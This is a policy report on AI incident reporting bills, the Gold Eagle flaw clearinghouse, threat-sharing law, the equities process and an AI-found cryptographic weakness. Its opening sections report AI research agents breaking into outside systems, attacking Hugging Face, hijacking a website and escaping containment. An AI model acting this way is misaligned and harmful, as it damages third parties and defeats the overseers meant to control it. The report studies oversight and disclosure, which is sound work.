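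The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could hardly expect its own part to stay secret for long. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests, so the first wave of criticism didn't stop them from coming forward. But they did so before most of the subpoenas, so their disclosures are little evidence of how subpoenas affect companies' openness. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Outsiders can't count the incidents that companies haven't disclosed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

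Large developers have a financial incentive not to report incidents. Failing to report under SB 53 risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out about an incident, its expected penalty for hiding it is at most $200,000, which is probably less than the legal fees for answering one attorney general. The company might still report because it wants to obey the law or fears for its reputation.

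American aviation had this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish most of them. Pilots were reluctant to trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before the FAA sees the reports, and FAA rules forbid using them to punish pilots unless they concern accidents or crimes.

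Splitting the roles in this way would be harder for AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the industry could guess which one had lost track of 1,200 agents, whereas a report of a misread approach could have come from any of thousands of pilots. California's anonymised annual report will have the same problem if it covers only one or two incidents.

None of the laws in force properly separates collecting reports from enforcing the law. In California, one office receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, but SB 53 doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. New York's financial regulator will do both jobs, and the EU's AI Office already does. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system may have a similar problem because the FTC's chairman is one of the force's leaders. A company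 that reports a breach to the Pentagon may therefore worry that the FTC will soon learn of it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, takes a different approach by limiting what the government can do with a report. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covers. Those developers would have to report an incident within seven days of learning of it or reasonably believing it had happened.

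The list of reportable events is much longer than California's, and most of them count even if no one was hurt. It includes attempts by a model to evade oversight or get into systems without permission, credible attempts to steal model weights, and new abilities that could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build a weapon. Near misses also count when luck alone prevented serious harm. If Commerce had covered OpenAI's research model, the company would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by late July. It might have had to report in early June, because a team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May.

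Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies but would not have to. It would have to tell senior members of Congress, including the chairs of both intelligence committees, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or under way, and otherwise within 30 days. The public would have no right to see the reports. The bill doesn't require Commerce to tell the company what the department or an intelligence agency concluded.

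In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action, and the same limits would apply to an intelligence agency that received a copy. The 2015 sharing act gives companies comparable protection for information about cyber threats. A developer that hid an incident could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. If a company conceals an incident for 60 days, with the same 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty rises to as much as $24 million.

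The protection covers only the report, so governments could still act on what they learned elsewhere. Under this bill, California could still have sued OpenAI using Hugging Face's records and what OpenAI had published. The protection matters most when an incident has no outside victim, because the report might then be the only evidence. Officials who read that a company's containment had failed three times could not use the report to impose stricter rules on it. That is a serious restriction on a regulator, but without the protection the regulator might never have heard about the failures.

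Commerce and other agencies could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security, an exception that companies would surely notice. Commerce, which would receive the reports, also made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, citing national security. A developer could report an incident in good faith and receive an export control letter in response. Moving the reports to an office with no power over products, as aviation did, would address this problem better than limiting their use, as long as that office could still raise the alarm in an emergency.

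Arnold and Llerena suggest gentler ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company could send a brief notice while it is still dealing with an incident and provide the details later. It could also report on its internal models at regular intervals, which would save time and remove an incentive to rush assessments just before a release. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate when the first report isn't enough, though this would bring back some of the fear that the other measures are meant to reduce.

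Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, before the public had heard of the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and no action since the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A second House bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, went to the science committee on 18 June and has not had a vote (FastDemocracy's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026)). In the Senate, the Secure AI Development Act, which is meant to improve how the government tracks AI incidents, dates from 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the attack (AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026)). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan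 AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If a federal reporting law passes, California may receive fewer incident reports. SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California.

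## How are software flaws and threat intelligence exchanged?

American companies were telling the government about software flaws and attacks long before anyone asked them to report AI incidents. A federal law has protected companies that share this information since 2015. The government's response to a flaw depends on which agency learns of it. CISA wants the software's maker to patch it, while the NSA may want to use it against a foreign target first.

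### Why AI raised the stakes

Since spring 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos have found serious flaws faster than software owners can patch them. The maker has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that the patch doesn't break anything else. Then every user has to install it, which a hospital may put off for months because it can't easily switch off its equipment.

Hackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites a March estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches lagged behind attacks by seven days on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it is weak evidence about the typical flaw.

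The pressure is greatest on open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Commercial products contain a lot of it, and few companies record which parts they use. When hackers exploited the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and the industry needed months to find and fix the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. AI models may now find many such flaws at about the same time. Flaws found by AI are also flooding CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, and the quality of its data has fallen, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*.

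AI threats may not require new channels. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that a phishing email written by AI may turn out to be no different from any other phishing email. He thought some existing channels could probably be copied for AI threats, but that policymakers still had a lot to learn.

### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The Trump administration built a new channel for sharing software flaws. The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, twelve days late. The White House (2026) said it would run on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests it got no new money.

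People report software flaws through a website called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. Anyone can submit a report. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, they can do so anonymously, but this limits how much they can take part in discussing the case.

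Gold Eagle's software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. If five banks run the same model on the same open-source library, they may report the same flaw five times, but the volunteer who maintains the library should ideally get only one report. Reports that meet CISA's requirements open a case in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The clearinghouse is also meant to keep participants from scanning the same code.

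Secret knowledge could help most in the next step, ranking the flaws. If the government knows that a foreign service is already looking for a flaw, it could move that flaw up the list without giving a reason. But the hackers in the invented pump case could infer from a high ranking for an obscure pump controller that someone had been listening.

A team of engineers from industry and government then works on fixes, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle can't order companies to patch flaws, and CISA's binding directives don't apply to companies.

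The last step is to tell operators and the public about the flaw. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency collects a report, analyses it, works out a fix with the maker, allows time for users to apply it and then publishes the flaw. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if there is no patch. Some operators need to know before the public does, and at the launch, Gold Eagle's staff were still building a system to warn them without leaks.

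### Doubts about Gold Eagle

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at the launch the administration did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's other programmes. Later accounts filled some gaps but differ on who is in charge. CyberScoop writes that the Treasury manages the clearinghouse, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. The government hasn't named the participating companies, although Anthropic has said it would take part.

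It is also hard to tell whether Gold Eagle has achieved anything. By early December the government did not appear to have published how many flaws it had received or how many had been fixed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had warned in August that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped". In October Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's vulnerability response chief, announced a move to another job after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

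Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He thinks the private sector is doing the work well, and that Congress had already given the public part of it to CISA, which he thinks the administration should restaff. There are many private schemes, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, the security firm Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favours decentralised disclosure, and points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos so they could look for flaws themselves.

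Moussouris is more sympathetic, but thinks the Treasury lacks the relationships the job requires. Researchers have trusted Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre for decades, but it doesn't have enough analysts for a programme this large, so reports might wait for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for hackers, and Luta Security notes that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months.

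The critics have the better case on scanning, because researchers all over the world will go on scanning what they like and Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who join. But the private schemes can't rank flaws as well as Gold Eagle could, because they don't know what foreign intelligence services are after. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, is sceptical of much of the programme but says that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government". A smaller Gold Eagle that did only this might be more useful than the one in the order.

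### What the 2015 sharing act protects

A company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw in its own product may be giving it evidence against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) addresses that concern. Lawyers usually call it "CISA 2015", although it is not about the agency also known as CISA. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which include flaws and methods of attack, and "defensive measures", such as a patch or a rule that blocks an attacker's address.

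The act's main protections are these:

- Nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator or defensive measure in the way the act lays down. For most reports to the government, this means sending them through the Homeland Security Department's system.
- Competitors can exchange indicators and help each other with defences without breaking antitrust law.
- The shared information is exempt from federal and state public records laws, and the company keeps any trade secret or legal privilege in it.
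- Federal, state and local governments can't use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

In exchange, companies have to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act doesn't require anyone to share anything.

As an exception to the limit on regulators, an agency with authority over cybersecurity may use shared information to inform new rules for computer systems. This is particularly relevant to banks because the Treasury houses both Gold Eagle and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that future guidance from bank regulators could refer to the clearinghouse. So a bank that reports a flaw shouldn't be fined on the basis of that report, but the report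 may contribute to a stricter rule for every bank.

The act also requires Homeland Security to pass on what it receives to six other civilian and security bodies, including the Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments and ODNI. Privacy groups opposed the bill in 2015 partly because of this requirement. The government may use the information only for listed purposes, mainly defending computer systems, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. Gathering foreign intelligence isn't on the list, though an outsider would have trouble discovering if an agency broke this rule.

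The act doesn't cover everything AI developers might want to share. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it write attack code may be covered as a way of defeating a security control. A test result showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen almost certainly isn't covered, because it isn't about a threat to a computer system. Two developers who want to share findings on biological misuse therefore need some other protection against antitrust claims.

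Companies may also be unsure how the act applies to Gold Eagle. Wiley advises them to check whether their plans qualify and to look for further protection in the clearinghouse's terms. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said there was little detail about those protections and pointed to SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers broke into. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors, and dropped the case two years later. In a case like that, the act would give some protection to information shared through its channels, but not to the same facts in the company's own emails.

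### A law that keeps running out

The 2015 sharing act had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down. Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January. In February 2026 Congress renewed it until 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, counts "a handful". The second lapse apparently lasted only days, around the end of January.

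On 8 December 2026 the act was still in force but was due to expire in three days. That day the House published a bipartisan spending bill that would extend it again and keep the government open until 19 March.

Hardly anyone objects to the act's main provisions. The administration wants a ten-year renewal, as do banks, utilities and other industries. In November, these industries asked Congress to add one to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible. Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), and has long accused CISA of pressuring social media companies to remove lawful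 posts. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to take over the committee, so the deadlock may soon end.

The short renewals do harm even when they arrive on time, because a company's lawyers have to decide whether to connect its systems to a government programme for years when they can't tell whether the protection will last even a few months. If it lapses, information the company has already shared stays protected, but new reports don't get protection. At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

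### Patch it or keep it?

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a brand of network router that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. If it tells the manufacturer, the hospitals become safer, but the army also gets the patch. If it keeps quiet, it may be able to read the army's messages for years, but anyone else who finds the flaw may be able to exploit it too.

The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. Its review board has representatives from ten agencies: the Defense Department (including the NSA), the CIA, ODNI, the Justice Department (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. A National Security Council official directs the process, and the NSA serves as its secretariat.

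An agency that finds a flaw nobody else seems to know about reports it to the secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle an objection, the board tries to reach a consensus and takes a majority vote if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the manufacturer should normally hear within seven business days. Once a year, the board reviews the flaws that have been kept secret.

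The members must weigh how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. They can also choose an option between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret. For instance, the government can tell hospitals to change a setting on the router without saying why, much as it would in a tearline.

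Critics object most to the secrecy. ODNI disclosed that the government had released 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years and apparently held back. It didn't say how many flaws the government kept. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. The rules also exempt flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or private sellers. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

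The civilian departments have a formal majority, but the NSA probably finds many of the flaws, and its staff administer the process. A Commerce official would need a lot of confidence to tell NSA staff that a flaw was worth less than they thought.

The WannaCry attack is the standard example of the risk of keeping software flaws secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after thieves had taken the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool against computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch, and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

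The best argument for keeping flaws secret is that other people rarely find the same ones. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, studied about 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943⁵), so disclosing it would often protect nobody from a real attacker.

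AI probably weakens this defence a good deal. If thousands of people can run a similar model on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to 50%, the chance of a second discovery within five years would be 97%, and half of the flaws the board kept secret would be known to someone else before their first annual review. A board that releases 39 flaws in a year also couldn't debate hundreds in a week, so it would have to sort most of them by a general rule. The safest rule would be to disclose a flaw unless an agency objects.

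The conflict is more direct with Gold Eagle, because the June order makes the NSA one of the agencies to consult on a clearinghouse that collects unpatched flaws. Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the equities process or promises that the NSA won't use what companies send in. The 2015 sharing act's limits on use should prevent that where they apply. The NSA also has a defensive job. The day after Gold Eagle opened, the NSA joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing advice on how to disclose flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A written promise not to use the submissions would require little of the government and would give companies something to show their lawyers when deciding whether to take part.

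### Does sharing work?

The longest-running test of government sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2016 and CISA now runs. Members' computers automatically send and receive indicators in a standard format. If a bank spots a suspicious internet address, a power company's firewall can in principle block it minutes later.

Most members received indicators but never contributed any. In June 2018 Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that participation fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. One cause was that an important federal contributor stopped sending data because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy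 for recruiting members.

The 93% exaggerates the loss, since one contributor can send millions of indicators and many of them are worthless. The lack of context in the indicators members get back is a more serious problem. In 2022 the inspector general reported that there was often too little for anyone to act on. A typical indicator might be an internet address with no information about who had used it, against whom or when. If the power company blocks the address, it may cut off a harmless customer who now shares it. Security agencies often consider the missing context sensitive, so a faster system won't supply it.

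Gold Eagle could easily repeat this pattern. Companies would report flaws, hear nothing for months and gradually stop reporting them. But flaw reports have one advantage over reports of internet addresses, because the sender can see whether a patch comes out.

### Industry sharing centres

Companies exchange much of the useful information among themselves. Since a presidential directive in 1998, industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres, non-profit bodies that collect reports from their members, remove the names and send out warnings. The banks' centre dates from 1999. A bank may use it to tell rivals about an attack that it wouldn't report to its regulator. Some centres have analysts with security clearances who can read secret reports and advise members on what to look for.

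The centres depend on funding and on private meetings with officials, and the government has reduced its support for both. In March 2025 Homeland Security closed the advisory council that let companies and agencies meet confidentially. That September it stopped funding the centre for state and local governments, which now charges its members. A small town's water department probably needs the warnings more than a large bank does, but it is less able to pay for them.

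The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar centre for AI. Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and ONCD so that operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats involving AI. Gold Eagle has since taken on part of that work, and its launch announcement doesn't mention the AI centre. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, so it isn't an obvious place to report that a foreign service has been stealing a model's abilities by querying it millions of times, or that criminals have found a new way round the model's safeguards.

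In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information with each other about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Officials have no right to see what they exchange.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

To show how widely a warning may be shared, most members of these groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that British officials devised in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of security teams, now maintains it.

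| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the meeting or conversation |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and anyone who wants to share the information more widely has to ask the sender. No one needs a clearance or a secure room. An AI developer could warn its competitors about a new jailbreak under AMBER+STRICT, then relabel the warning GREEN as soon as they had all blocked it. Declassifying a secret report on the same jailbreak could take weeks.

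The labels depend on trust. A person who leaks a RED warning may lose their place in the group, but ignoring the label isn't by itself a crime, unlike leaking a classified report. ONCD told federal agencies in November 2024 to follow the labels as far as the law allows. But a label alone can't keep a document from a court or from someone who requests it under a public records law. The 2015 sharing act can block the records request if the warning counts as a cyber threat indicator and the company sends it while the act is in force.

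## How do agencies look ahead and warn one another?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of future risks, whereas clearinghouses and sharing centres deal with things somebody has already found, such as a flaw or a suspicious internet address. Civilian and security agencies do some of this scanning together because the signs may turn up in a mathematics journal, a company's test results or an intercepted phone call.

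### From signal to trigger

A scan starts with signals. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but it was still a signal because an AI model had made a research advance in cryptography, which keeps online data private.

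Analysts then build scenarios from the signals. In one, someone uses AI to find a cheap way to break the encryption that banks use. In another, AI helps break only encryption schemes that nobody has deployed. Each scenario has to be specific enough for a planner to work out what would fail and who could exploit the failure.

Agencies next judge how likely each risk is and what its impact would be. A civilian department usually knows more about impact, for instance how long a hospital could run without its records. A security agency can better judge whether a hostile state wants to attack the hospital. One department then has to own the risk, which means preparing a plan and answering for the plan if it fails.

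The plan also needs a trigger, an event that officials agree in advance will start it. For encryption, the trigger could be two separate laboratories reporting a weakness in a method already in use. Without a trigger, officials have to argue again after every new signal about whether the situation is serious enough to act.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sits within the security service MI5, sets Britain's terrorism threat level on a five-step scale from "low" to "critical". Police forces and stadium managers can adjust their security to match without seeing the intelligence behind it.

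### Britain's secret assessment and its public register

The Cabinet Office runs the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious emergencies Britain could face. The National Risk Register is the public version. Its January 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from floods to chemical attacks.

Each risk has a lead department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Officials score that scenario, rather than a typical one, from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact.

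| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 |

Deaths are only one measure of impact. Officials also look at economic cost, essential services, the environment and security, among other things.

In the pandemic scenario, half the population catches the disease and 2.5% of those infected die. In a population of 67 million, that would mean about 840,000 deaths. The register gives this scenario a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5.

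The likelihood scores cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for deliberate attacks, which makes the scores harder to compare. For example, a cyber attack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be about 10% (1 − 0.96^2.5), and a flood with that likelihood would score 4.

Relying on one worst case can also mislead planners. The public inquiry into Covid-19 found in 2024 that Britain had focused its preparations too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had concentrated on coping with a disease instead of stopping its spread. Planners could make the same mistake with AI if they prepared only for a model that attacks the power grid.

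AI has no entry of its own among the 89 risks. The government treats it as a chronic risk, one that does damage over a long period and makes other emergencies more likely or more severe. In July 2025 it published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI. This approach is sensible for a technology that affects so many other risks, but it keeps AI off the main likelihood and impact chart. As a result, a sudden loss of control over a model, for example, has no public score.

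The public version leaves out little about floods, because rainfall records aren't secret. It leaves out much more about attacks, because officials estimate their likelihood from the attackers' intentions, their abilities and the weaknesses of their targets, and security agencies want to keep that information secret. The manager of a water company can learn from the register that the government worries about cyber attacks on infrastructure, but not that a particular group is interested in pump controllers. Outside experts also can't tell whether a score is based on good intelligence or on a guess. A House of Lords committee complained about the secrecy of the process in 2021, and the government published considerably more in the next edition.

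Security agencies also issue forecasts outside the register. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement from June 2026: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, later forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The two forecasts are compatible, since an attack within months would also fall within two years. But a hospital deciding when to replace old scanners would find a probability and a description of the attack more useful.

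### American threat assessments

The nearest American equivalent of the register is the Annual Threat Assessment, which federal law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish. Congress can receive the secret parts in a classified annex.

The US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment uses standard terms for likelihood, and a 2015 directive assigns each a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. In the March 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

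The assessment deals mainly with hostile states, criminals and terrorists. It doesn't score threats by impact or assign departments to prepare for them. An accident inside an American AI company would fit poorly in it, though such an accident might matter more than many of the foreign threats.

The Strategic Futures Group, a small unit in the National Intelligence Council, looked further ahead for the intelligence agencies. It produced *Global Trends*, a public report with a horizon of up to two decades that had appeared about every four years since 1997. The 2008 edition described how a new respiratory virus might cause a pandemic.

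In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the group would close. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. The public never saw the draft, so outsiders can't judge whether the accusation was fair. The Super Intelligence Force's report, due by February 2027, may cover some of the same ground for AI. But it comes from officials who have policies to defend, and no one has announced a second.

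### The 2024 proposal for an early warning system

Forecasters can only use the signals that reach them, and many of the best signals about AI appear inside the companies that build it. Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy address this problem in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is something a model can do that has both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as finding flaws in software.

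The idea comes from the way researchers disclose software flaws. A "finder", who may work for a developer or be an outside tester, reports evidence of a dangerous capability to a central coordinator in the government. The coordinator checks the report, decides how urgent it is and passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger. If a model were unusually good at designing toxins, for example, the defenders might include health officials and the firms that sell DNA. Ideally, they would have months to prepare before the public could use such a model.

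The proposal called for Congress to designate a coordinator and clarify which reports developers must make. It emphasised the coordinator because defending against a capability may involve dozens of organisations that have never worked together, whereas a product's maker can patch a flaw in it.

Parts of this now exist. CAISI can receive findings under its voluntary agreements, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings together many of the agencies that would act as defenders. Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws but not of what models can do, the June order's reviews cover only hacking, and the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system is still a plan. Congress still hasn't designated a coordinator or required developers to report capabilities, and no single place accepts finders' reports of all dangerous capabilities.

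### What the parties to the encryption case have confirmed

Late in 2026, a real warning about encryption passed through these incomplete arrangements. It probably concerned public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can open it. The method is safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number.

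A big enough quantum computer could solve these problems, so governments had been preparing replacements for years. NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in August 2024. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the most valuable federal systems to the new cryptography, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

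On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. According to the NSA's advisory, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, the NSA said in a joint statement with ONCD and CISA that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

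The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government doesn't approve for these networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance didn't say anyone had broken them. It also allowed a longer version of RSA as a stopgap, which suggests the agency didn't think RSA had been broken.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly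 when they made the discoveries.

Britain's NCSC separately confirmed the discovery on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

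### What rests on anonymous sources

The better-known parts of the story are less certain. VandeHei writes that the developers had been talking privately with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. By this account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The most serious claim is that the government asked for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story of 3 December. According to the story, which cited people familiar with the matter, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether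 all the companies complied.

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies, the NSA and the NCSC | Confirmed |
| They reported them to the US government | Both companies and the NSA | Confirmed |
| CAISI received the warnings too | VandeHei | Anonymous |
| The warnings began in the summer | VandeHei | Anonymous; the companies say only "recent months" |
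| The government asked for a pause | The Times and VandeHei | Anonymous; the NSA pushed back |

On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency could be right that it isn't slowing AI and still have made a narrow request about cryptography, since two companies could set aside one research topic without slowing anything else. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause. Two news organisations reported the request, which makes it fairly believable, but they may have relied on the same sources.

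### A confusing week

The public warning came at a bad time, when rumours were already circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The attack it described was theoretical, but Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of these structures.

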